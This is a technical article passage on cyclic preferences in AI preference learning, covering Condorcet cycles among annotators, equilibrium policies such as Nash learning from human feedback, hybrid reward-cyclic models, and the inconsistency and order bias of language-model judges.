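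Okahara and colleagues also applied the method to 10,693 fights among ten canaries in the 1930s. About 57% of the squared strength fitted a ranking and 43% was cyclic. Males usually dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates. These two patterns explained 82% of the part that fitted a ranking and 34% of the cyclic part, so some of the cycles came from the birds' sex and pairing. For cases like this, they suggest ranking blocks of options and leaving the order within each block open. At their strictest setting, all ten canaries fell into one block, which left them unranked.

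Singh and Davidov instead look for a few cycles of three that explain most of the misfit. In a simulation with 20 options and two hidden cycles, their method had about a ninth of the error of fitting scores alone. Estimating every pair separately was nearly as bad as fitting scores alone, because it treated all the noise as real. They also found three cycles in the 2022–23 season of English football's Premier League, one among Chelsea, Liverpool and Manchester United. This result is tentative, since each pair of teams met only twice and a more common statistical method found no cycles.

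Missing comparisons can hide a cycle. If nobody had compared C with A in the first example, scores of 5, 2 and 0 would fit the other two preferences exactly, and the cyclic share would be zero instead of 86%. The scores would predict that people choose A over C more than 99% of the time, when they actually choose C 73% of the time. Okahara and colleagues point out that estimates for pairs nobody has compared come from the model's assumptions, not from the data. A low cyclic share is therefore reassuring only if people have compared enough pairs to reveal any cycles.

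### Whether to remove cycles at all

If cycles are mistakes, removing them improves the data. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) removes a minimum feedback arc set from an AI judge's preferences before using them for training, and argues that the preferences involved in the most cycles are probably random errors. But its proof assumes that the answers have a true ranking disturbed by random errors, so it can't show that a particular cycle is a mistake. Jiang and colleagues warn that cycles may be a real feature of the data, especially when people judge by several criteria.

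In 2020, Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain proposed a method much like least squares for making human preferences consistent. They imagine a map where each point is a possible state of the world, such as a certain level of wealth and security. An arrow at each point shows which change a person would want from there, and how strongly. If the person has a utility function, the arrows point uphill on it, but no utility function fits all the arrows if they swirl. They suggested splitting the arrows into an uphill part and a swirling part and keeping only the uphill part. An AI system could then learn a consistent utility function from inconsistent human preferences.

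The arrows may swirl only because the map omits an attribute that affects the choices. Suppose it shows cars by weight and sportiness but not by price. If a buyer chose between the cars at different prices, her preferences might seem cyclic on the map even if they are transitive once price is included.

Cyclic preferences can also be reasonable. For the traveller with three flats, removing the cyclic part of her preferences between cities would remove exactly what she enjoys, which is travelling round them. If the options were whole travel histories instead of cities, her preferences would have no cyclic part.

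Critics of the proposal also objected that pooling people's preferences can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are transitive, so there may be no individual mistake to correct. In the three-option example, both methods put A first. A powerful AI system that maximised the repaired scores would bring about A, although 73% of people prefer C to A.

One critic imagined an AI referee that doesn't maximise a utility function. It blocks a change if a majority prefers the current outcome, unless the proposed outcome beats some third option that beats the current one. For example, if majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the referee allows a change from A to B because B beats C and C beats A. It allows every change in a three-way cycle like this, which avoids imposing a ranking but could let the group keep cycling forever.

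A defender of consistency replied that any outcome people would accept from such a referee could also be at the top of some ranking, so a consistent system could do just as well. The critic answered that this assumes the designer picks the right ranking, and that a powerful system maximising a slightly wrong one could do great harm. That risk is a good reason to limit what the system may do on its own, but it applies to any utility function, including one learned from transitive preferences. A utility function could also give weight to leaving decisions to people.

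The objection applies more strongly to discarding the cyclic part without recording it. A designer who must choose one option may have good reason to choose A, but the scores alone don't show that most people prefer C to A. Some reward models, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the cyclic part and use it in training.

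## Annotators whose majority preference is a cycle

When a group's majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking of the options contradicts the majority on at least one pair. The alternative to ranking is to train a system towards a policy that no other policy beats.

### Three consistent annotators

Suppose three annotators rank three chatbot answers:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
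| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Two thirds of the group support each preference, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in 1785.

If every annotator is consistent, the three majorities in the cycle cannot all be larger than two-thirds. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three percentages add up to at most 200%.

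### When a reward model can match the majority

An exact Bradley-Terry fit requires the log-odds to sum to zero around every cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that whenever a majority prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle.

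No scores can fit a cycle, as the first section showed. If there is no cycle, a simple procedure finds scores that fit. It starts with any answer and keeps moving to one that a majority prefers to the current one. Without a cycle it never returns to an earlier answer, so it eventually reaches one that beats all the others. It gives that answer the highest score, removes it and repeats with the remaining answers.

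Checking the answers three at a time is enough to detect a cycle, because any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle.

Cycles are fairly rare among three answers. If three annotators each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. But Liu, Long and colleagues proved that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The result holds under either of two models of how annotators rank answers. In the first, all rankings are equally likely. In the second, called the Luce model, each answer has a fixed weight, and an annotator fills each place in order by drawing from the remaining answers with probability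 proportional to their weights. The weights must stay between fixed limits, so that no answer is overwhelmingly better than another.

The result depends on keeping the number of annotators fixed while the number of answers grows. Under the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks one answer above another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. With enough annotators, the majority would follow the weights, and there would be no cycle as long as the weights differ. So the cycles in this version of the theorem come from chance variation in small panels. Many datasets fit that description, but such cycles don't show that the wider population has cyclic preferences. A single cycle among thousands of answers is also enough to satisfy the theorem, even if it involves only answers that a trained chatbot would never give.

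### How often cycles appear in real data

Few studies have measured how often majority preferences form a cycle, because most datasets don't include several people's judgments of the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes its Community Alignment dataset as the first preference dataset in which several annotators judged answers to the same prompts. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people did so.

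The most direct measurement comes from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which panels of five professional graphic designers compared images from four AI models, using 80 prompts for each of nine criteria. No individual designer's choices formed a cycle, but the majority's did for about 12% of prompts overall, and for 6% to 15% depending on the criterion. Five people ranking at random would produce a cycle for 21% of prompts. Zhu and colleagues also drew panels of the same size from older datasets and found cycles in 11% of cases for sushi, 15% for films and 6% for the quality of AI-generated images.

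They conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking, with individual variation around it. If the panels had consisted of factions with opposed tastes, cycles should have been more common than under random ranking. The evidence is clearest for the four criteria with cycle rates significantly below 21%. The rates for the other five, with only 80 prompts each, did not differ significantly from chance. Many of the cycles may also be due to the small size of the panel, since almost half of all pairs split three to two and one designer changing her mind would have reversed the result.

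*Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) pooled crowd workers' judgments of search results and found that 96% of triples with a strict preference in each pair were transitive and 4% were cyclic. The designers' rate is similar. Four images form four triples, and at most two of these can be cyclic at once, so cycles in 12% of prompts mean that 3% to 6% of triples are cyclic. When the workers could also declare a tie, only 75% of triples were transitive. The failures came mostly from ties. When the workers tied A with B and B with C, they tied A with C only 32% of the time on average. Such failures are to be expected if, as Luce argued, some differences are too small to notice.

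The best evidence for chatbots concerns whole models rather than individual answers. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three small models in 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena. But *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model it selected from the Arena data, although the votes violated stricter conditions. In the 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models that Xing analyzed, the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared strength, slightly more than the roughly 2.5% that noise alone would produce. The excess seems largest for coding prompts. The votes also pool different prompts and voters, and this pooling alone can create a cyclic part.

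Some developers treat cycles as labelling errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checks labels against a reward model matched to human judgments, and corrects or gives less weight to labels that contradict it. This may remove many real mistakes. But a model that gives each response a single score cannot agree with every judgment in a cycle, so the check would flag at least one of them even if the annotators meant them all.

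### A policy that no answer beats

Now suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. These percentages add up to 210%, so either at least a tenth of the people have cyclic preferences themselves, or the rates come from different groups or from partly random choices.

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, Bradley-Terry again ranks options by average win rate. A averages 65%, from 90% against B and 40% against C. C averages 50% and B 35%. The fitted scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. They imply that people choose A over C 60% of the time and C over B 60% of the time, so the model reverses two majority preferences when reversing one would have been enough to remove the cycle. A chatbot trained without limit to maximize these scores would always give A, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

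If nobody had compared A with B, the scores would instead put B first, C second and A last.

An equilibrium policy chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats it more than half the time. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to how far the vote between the other two is from an even split. That distance is 10 points for B against C, 10 for C against A, and 40 for A against B. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 10:10:40, or 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

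To check this, suppose an opponent always answers A. It meets A a sixth of the time and ties, meets B a sixth of the time and wins 90%, and meets C two thirds of the time and wins 40%:

$$\tfrac{1}{6}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.9) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.4) = 0.5$$

The same sum gives 0.5 for B and for C. Since no single answer does better than even, no mixture of answers does either.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
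|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Always B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| Always C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Social choice theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that it is a suitable goal for training language models, partly because it respects clear majorities. If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, even if some of the others form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, without ties, the policy mixes answers only when no such winner exists. In the 2023 Arena votes, the cycle among weaker models would therefore not affect a policy choosing between them and GPT-4.

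### Which answer serves the user better?

The equilibrium looks less attractive to someone who asks one question and gets one answer. People split evenly between it and always answering A. One time in six it gives B, and 90% of people prefer A to B. Against an answer chosen uniformly at random from the three, people prefer A 60% of the time and the equilibrium's answer 50% of the time.

The equilibrium is better than a fixed answer only if the alternative may be the one that beats the fixed answer. That could matter to a company whose competitor can study its chatbot and offer whatever most people prefer to it. For an ordinary user there is no such opponent, and always answering A seems at least as good as the equilibrium. A's worst case is a 60–40 loss, the same as C's, but its win is much larger.

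Mixing makes more sense as a way to treat people fairly. With Condorcet's three annotators, always giving A would suit the first annotator best and the second worst. An even mixture gives each annotator their favourite a third of the time. But it doesn't give more people their favourite, because the answer still doesn't depend on who is asking. If the cycle comes from differences in taste, asking users whether they want a short answer or a thorough one would serve them better than either policy.

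*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also argues that mixing makes the policy less sensitive to the exact make-up of the population. Suppose there are three types of people, each with one firm preference and no view on the other pairs. Type 1 prefers Y to X, type 2 prefers X to Z, and type 3 prefers Z to Y. If they make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, Bradley-Terry ranks X first. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, it ranks Y first, and a fully trained chatbot switches from always giving X to always giving Y. The equilibrium moves only from 35% X, 35% Y and 30% Z to 32%, 32% and 36%.

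But the equilibrium can jump too. In the 90-60-60 example, suppose support for C over A falls from 60% to just above 50%. The policy then gives C about 80% of the time and A about 20%. If support falls to just below 50%, A beats both B and C, and the policy gives A every time.

### Training towards the equilibrium

A developer cannot work out the chances by hand for every possible text. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from Google DeepMind researchers, replaces the calculation with a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its answer to the other model's. The researchers estimate this probability by training a preference model, a network that reads both answers together.

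The simplest approach is to let the model play against itself and make winning answers more likely. In the 90-60-60 example, a model that starts with an even mixture will first give A more often, because A beats B so heavily. As B becomes rare, A loses that advantage and C, which beats A, gains. Once C is common, B starts to gain because it beats C. The policy can keep circling the equilibrium without settling.

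The DeepMind method, Nash-MD, steadies the process by pulling both players towards the original model. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. An opponent, which is a blend of the current model and the original one, writes another.
3. The preference model estimates the chance that people would prefer the current model's answer.
4. Training makes that answer more likely if the chance is above 50% and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

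In the idealised version, the blend $\bar\pi$ and the next policy are

$$\bar\pi(y) \propto \pi(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{\text{next}}(y) \propto \bar\pi(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \bar\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\mu$ is the original model, $\eta$ is the step size, $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty, and $P(y \succ \bar\pi)$ is the chance that people prefer answer $y$ to one from the blend. The $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

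The penalty makes the equilibrium unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that it curves each player's payoff so that there is only one best point. The penalty also moves the equilibrium towards the original model. If the original model gives A, B and C equally often and $\tau$ is 0.1, the equilibrium in the example is about 39% A, 13% B and 48% C, and C beats this mixture 52.6% of the time. With $\tau$ at 0.01, it is 19% A, 15% B and 66% C, much closer to the equilibrium without the penalty.

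The researchers proved that after $T$ steps of suitably decreasing size, the distance between the policy and this target is at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

using a standard measure of distance between probabilities. The guarantee covers the final policy, whereas many older methods guarantee only that the average of all the policies approaches an equilibrium. For a language model, using that average would mean storing many copies. A weaker penalty weakens the guarantee, though. To bring the bound down to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps when $\tau$ is 0.1, and about 8 million when it is 0.01. The proof also assumes exact preferences and a separate adjustable probability for every answer, so it doesn't cover a neural network.

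The researchers tested the method on summarising text, with another language model as the judge. The best version, trained against a mixture of mostly the current model and a small share of the original, won 60% of comparisons with a model trained on ordinary scores. Plain self-play won 49% against that same model, and training only against the original won 15%. The researchers warn that the experiment doesn't fairly compare equilibrium training with training on scores, because the two approaches used different learned models of preference. The experiment also doesn't show that the preferences contained cycles.

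Later methods simplify the loop. In self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. Training then raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lowers the rest, in proportion to how far each answer's win rate is from 50%.

### Adding a cyclic part to the score

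The general preference model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), gives each answer a short list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which place the answer on a circle. An answer beats those up to half a turn anticlockwise from it, so three evenly spaced answers form a cycle. The network processes each answer only once, and a simple formula then gives the preference for any pair, which takes less computation than running the network on every pair.

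But this simple version cannot represent a fourth answer that beats all three, because everything an answer beats lies within half a turn, and the members of a cycle spread around the whole circle. Longer lists can represent more patterns of preference, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that for any fixed length, some cycle cannot be represented together with an answer that beats all its members.

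The hybrid reward-cyclic model in the same paper adds the two approaches together. The log-odds of preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ are

$$(r_i - r_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

The first part is the Bradley-Terry difference in scores. In the second, cyclic part, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the answers' lists of numbers, and $W$ combines them so that swapping the answers reverses the sign. The cyclic part has a maximum size, so an answer with a high enough score always beats the others.

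With scores of 0.6 for A, 0 for C and −0.6 for B, the hybrid can reproduce the 90-60-60 example exactly, apart from rounding:

| Preference | Score part | Cyclic part | Log-odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| B over C | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| C over A | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |

This is the same split that the Hodge decomposition makes, but a trained network can apply it to new answers.

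Both models can learn cycles when the data contain them, though researchers had to construct the test cases. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built them from answers rated separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changed which quality decided each pair, as Tversky's employer does. In one such test, with a clear winner above a cycle of three, the hybrid found the winner sooner than the general preference model and ended up more accurate. This confirms that the design works, but it isn't evidence that annotators often produce such cycles.

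On RewardBench 2, where a model has to tell good answers from bad ones, the gains were small:

| Network | Bradley-Terry | Best general preference model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Other design choices had effects of similar size. In one version of the larger hybrid, removing a constraint on the cyclic part raised accuracy by 0.6 points. The benchmark doesn't test cycles either, so the improvement may come from the network's extra flexibility.

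The researchers also used the hybrid to train chatbots, with a schedule that emphasises the scores at first and gradually brings in the cyclic part. A 9-billion-parameter model won 38.4% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark before training. Training with SPPO on ordinary scores raised this to 48.8%, and training with the hybrid and the new schedule raised it to 52.2%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without a cyclic part. The judges in these tests were also language models.

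### What the equilibrium costs

An equilibrium policy gives users random answers, so someone who asks the same question twice may get A and then C, and may reasonably wonder which is the system's actual answer. This is tolerable for a poem but less so for advice about medication. The finished product also has to keep this randomness. If a developer sets the chatbot to always give its most likely answer, the policy in the example becomes "always C", which loses to B 60% of the time.

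The developer also loses a general-purpose score, which they could use to pick the best of ten drafts, reject answers below a threshold, or check whether this month's model is better than last month's. A preference model only compares answers, and if the preferences among three drafts form a cycle, none of them is the best. The developer can use an average win rate against a fixed set of answers as a substitute score, but it depends on which answers are in the set. The hybrid keeps a score, but that score used alone would again rank A first, even though a majority prefers C to A. But a preference model depends less on which answers someone chose to compare, so a developer can reuse it for longer as the chatbot changes.

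Training is harder because the opponent keeps changing. A policy always wins exactly half the time against itself, so the developer needs outside opponents or judges to see whether it is improving. The guarantee for the schedule in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* covers only the average of all the policies. On one benchmark with the larger preference model, training without the schedule did slightly better after two rounds.

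Finally, an equilibrium policy can override a minority completely. Liu, Long and colleagues describe the policy as a way to preserve minority preferences, but this holds only when no answer beats all the others. In one of their examples, two annotators rank the answers X, Y, Z, and three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats both rivals by three to two, so the equilibrium policy always gives Z, the last choice of two of the five annotators. Bradley-Terry, the ordinary reward model, puts X first because X wins 70% of its comparisons on average and Z only 60%. X is the better compromise here, since every annotator ranks it first or second.

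Neither method measures how strongly annotators feel. The three who prefer Z may have only a slight preference, while the other two may find Z insulting or dangerous. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to pooled preferences in general, partly because these may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. They propose that the people affected should instead agree on standards for each system's role, such as those of a good assistant. Such standards could rule out Z before anyone counts votes, but people would still have to agree on the standards, and majority preferences among those can cycle too.

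## Language-model judges whose rankings depend on the comparison

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model to compare answers instead. They give the model an instruction and two answers, and it picks the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank chatbots and to train them.

Ranking twenty systems by comparing each with every other takes 190 pairings. Popular benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard need only 19, because they compare every system with one fixed opponent and rank each system by how often it beats that opponent. This method assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, since the judge never compares the other systems with each other.

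Suppose the judge prefers system A to B, B to C, and C to A. With A as the fixed opponent, the ranking is C, A, B, because C beats A and B loses to A. This puts C above B, even though the judge prefers B to C. The ranking is A, B, C with B as the opponent and B, C, A with C, so a different system comes first each time.

### The AlpacaEval experiment

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with twenty systems and AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order. The researchers recorded the probability the judge gave to each answer, averaged the four results, and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

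Their first measure is the share of instructions on which a judge's verdicts about three systems break transitivity. They chose four trios with different gaps in quality:

| Gaps between the three systems | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
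| Small, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Both small | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were least transitive when all three systems were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments were intransitive on more than a fifth of instructions, however much the systems differed in quality.

Most of these cases come from the tie rule rather than from cycles. Suppose a judge gives A 52% against B, B 52% against C, and A 54% against C. The Bradley-Terry model fits these numbers almost exactly. But under the tie rule, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, so the trio counts as non-transitive. Without the rule, the only non-transitive cases left are cycles and rare exact ties, and the large difference between the two judges disappears.

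The second measure captures smaller departures. For each pair in a trio, it uses the other two results to predict the win rate under Bradley-Terry, then takes the distance between the predicted and observed rates. The average distance is zero if Bradley-Terry fits exactly. For example, GPT-4-Turbo as a contestant won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo will also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 72%.

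### A ranking that changes without a cycle

Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the twenty systems when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. But the ranking still depended on the opponent. When they used each system in turn as the fixed opponent, only four systems had the same place in all twenty rankings. Across pairs of rankings, an average of 61% of systems had the same place in both.

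For example, suppose X beats Y on 55% of instructions and P on 60%, while Y beats P on 68%. There is no cycle, because X beats both others and Y beats P. But with P as the fixed opponent, Y ranks above X.

The judge could rank the three answers transitively on every instruction and still produce these percentages, because different systems do well on different instructions. The changes in ranking therefore show that comparing systems against a single opponent is a poor way to rank them, but not that GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were inconsistent.

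### The order of the answers

Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. If a judge gives 90% to whichever answer comes first, averaging over both orders gives each answer 50%, and the pair counts as a tie. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its preference for at least one pair in the trio when the order was swapped, which helps explain its many ties.

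When comparing the three closely matched systems, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answers whichever order they appeared in on 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of the 68 non-transitive cases was among those 217. The order of the answers did not necessarily cause the other 67, since answers of similar quality make both ties and order effects more likely.

A more direct test compares averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders with showing it each pair in one random order. Averaging reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%, depending on the trio, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's because it turned so many verdicts into ties.

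Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's criteria also shift from pair to pair, like those of Tversky's employer. A single case among 217 instructions is weak evidence for this, though they found up to ten such cases with other prompts. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria reduced the total from 68 to 64. Asking it to reason before answering made its verdicts less sensitive to order but raised the total to 153.

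### Comparing every system with every other

As a fix, Xu and colleagues propose a round robin, in which the judge compares every system with every other. They then fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results, using the judge's probabilities instead of counting each comparison as a win or a loss.

They compared the resulting ranking with the one from human votes in Chatbot Arena, after correcting for the judge's bias towards long answers. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 100% when two rankings are identical, rose from 95.0% with AlpacaEval's fixed opponent to 96.4% with the round robin. The Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, as the number of pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. Correcting for length made a larger difference. Without it, the fixed-opponent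 ranking reversed 35 pairs and the round-robin ranking reversed 30.

A round robin of twenty systems takes ten times as many comparisons as a fixed opponent. To save some of them, Xu and colleagues designed a tournament that adds one system at a time:

1. The new system meets a random opponent from those already ranked.
2. A Bradley-Terry fit updates the scores.
3. The new system meets the opponent with the closest score that it hasn't yet met.
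4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the new system has met enough opponents.

The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of systems, so adding a twentieth system takes 5 pairings instead of 19. In tests without the length correction, the tournament agreed with human votes almost as well as the full round robin did.

If a developer can use only one opponent to rank systems, a middling one works best. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 systems as the fixed opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking against Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked system, differed from the round-robin ranking on only 5 of 231 pairs. The ranking against o3, the strongest system, differed on 21. The judge preferred o3 to every rival on about 500 prompts, so those prompts gave no information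 about how the rivals compared. This would happen even with a perfectly transitive judge.

### Newer judges

Newer judges do not clearly produce fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo, whose rate was already low. *Voting with the Graph* found at least one cycle in 5.0% of sets of four answers with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and in 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. That corresponds to roughly 1% to 4% of triples, compared with 0.2% to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval. The tasks differ, so the small increase may not reflect a difference between the judges.

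Other intransitivity rates depend heavily on how researchers count. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates are higher than they would be for all triples, because the paper tests only those in which the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C.

At the other extreme, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports cycle rates of 0.0% for all six of its judges, including small versions of GPT-5.4. The paper counts a verdict as a tie if it changes when the two options are shown in the opposite order, so a cycle can appear only if all three of its verdicts are the same in both orders.

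Cycles can also affect many tasks even when few triples are cyclic. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four older models compare eight summaries of each document, which gives 56 triples per document. When the models judged coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. When judging fluency, one model had a cycle in two thirds of documents. Replacing the verdicts with the ranking closest to them did not consistently improve agreement with people.

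Order effects remain much more common than cycles. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of two summaries changed the preferred one in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Judges also tend to be less consistent when the answers are more similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested thirteen judges on 650 questions with six answers each. When the order of the two answers was swapped, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs if the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 25% if they all came from the same model. GPT-5-Chat's rates were 14% and 44%. The rates for people were 15% and 33%, but different people judged the two orders, so those figures include ordinary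 disagreement.

Feng and colleagues also counted how many verdicts they would have to change to get a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 30 verdicts on the similar answers, two for each of the 15 pairs, and an average of 4.1 had to change. A quarter of the pairs, or 3.75 on average, had inconsistent verdicts, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. Inconsistency within pairs therefore accounts for more than nine tenths of the changes, and cycles can account for at most the rest.

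A judge can change many verdicts when the answers are swapped without favouring either position overall. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of choosing the first answer was only 0.2 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini's changes towards the first position and towards the second must therefore nearly cancel out. Other judges strongly favour one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer in both orders for 794 pairs, and the first answer in both orders for only one.

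Recording every changed verdict as a tie discards information and creates many of the reported violations. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across the two orders and chooses the outcome with the highest total. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced the violation rate from 15.2% to 4.4%.

Inconsistent judges can still produce useful rankings, because they are mostly inconsistent about answers of similar quality. In Brocai and Becker's test on school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

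A judge can be unreliable without producing cycles, for example by inventing a new random ranking each time. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had models decide which emergency patients and homeless households should come first. A Llama model had the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

### Training on a judge's verdicts

At these rates, cycles should do little damage to a reward model, but order effects could do more. Suppose order decides a judge's verdict on 40% of pairs, and the judge picks the better answer on 90% of the rest. If the developer shuffles the answers, half of the order-driven verdicts will be right by chance, so 74% of the labels will be correct. The reward model then learns from noisier labels, but the errors aren't biased towards any kind of answer. But if the developer always puts a new chatbot's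 answers second, a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 will favour them, and the reward model may learn to reward their style.

*Voting with the Graph* tested the effect of cycles on training more directly, without a separate reward model. For each question, a judge compared several of a chatbot's answers in pairs, and training rewarded the answers that won most often. This raised the chatbot's score on Arena-Hard from 49.1 to 51.6. Removing cycles from the verdicts before assigning rewards raised it to 52.9, and using least-squares scores raised it to 52.5. The differences between these methods are small given that scores varied by about one point between training runs.

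Choosing the judge with the fewest cycles can also mean choosing a less accurate one. The same researchers tried several prompts for one judge. The prompt with the fewest cycles produced them in 2.3% of sets and was 76.8% accurate, while the most accurate prompt produced them in 6.7% of sets and was 85.7% accurate. The prompt with fewer cycles was more cautious and led the judge to declare more ties, which can't be part of a cycle but also don't identify the better answer.

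### What a round robin leaves out

A round robin averages each system's results across its opponents. As with reward models, if three systems form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin, they all get the same score, as they would if coin tosses decided the comparisons. The scores therefore can't be used to tell whether the judge's inconsistency is noise or a stable pattern.

A system's rank also depends on which other systems are included, because the ranking follows average win rates. In the earlier example, X averages 57.5% against Y and P, and Y averages 56.5% against X and P, so X comes first. If a fourth system that performs exactly like P is added, X's average rises to 58.3% and Y's to 60.3%. Y then comes first, even though the judge still prefers X to Y on 55% of instructions.

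Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this weakness to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below it. Bradley-Terry leaderboards in effect use the same rule. Its winner can change when other candidates enter or withdraw, as has long been known. Publishing the direct win rates alongside the ranking would at least let readers see that the judge prefers X to Y.

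## Whether a language model's own choices fit one utility function

Besides judging chatbots, language models make choices of their own, such as which investment to buy for a client. Anyone who delegates these choices would want to know whether they follow one stable ranking. Two studies seem to give opposite answers. One found that models' choices fit a single utility function more closely as the models get larger, and the other found that no single ranking explains the choices models make.

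### 500 states of the world

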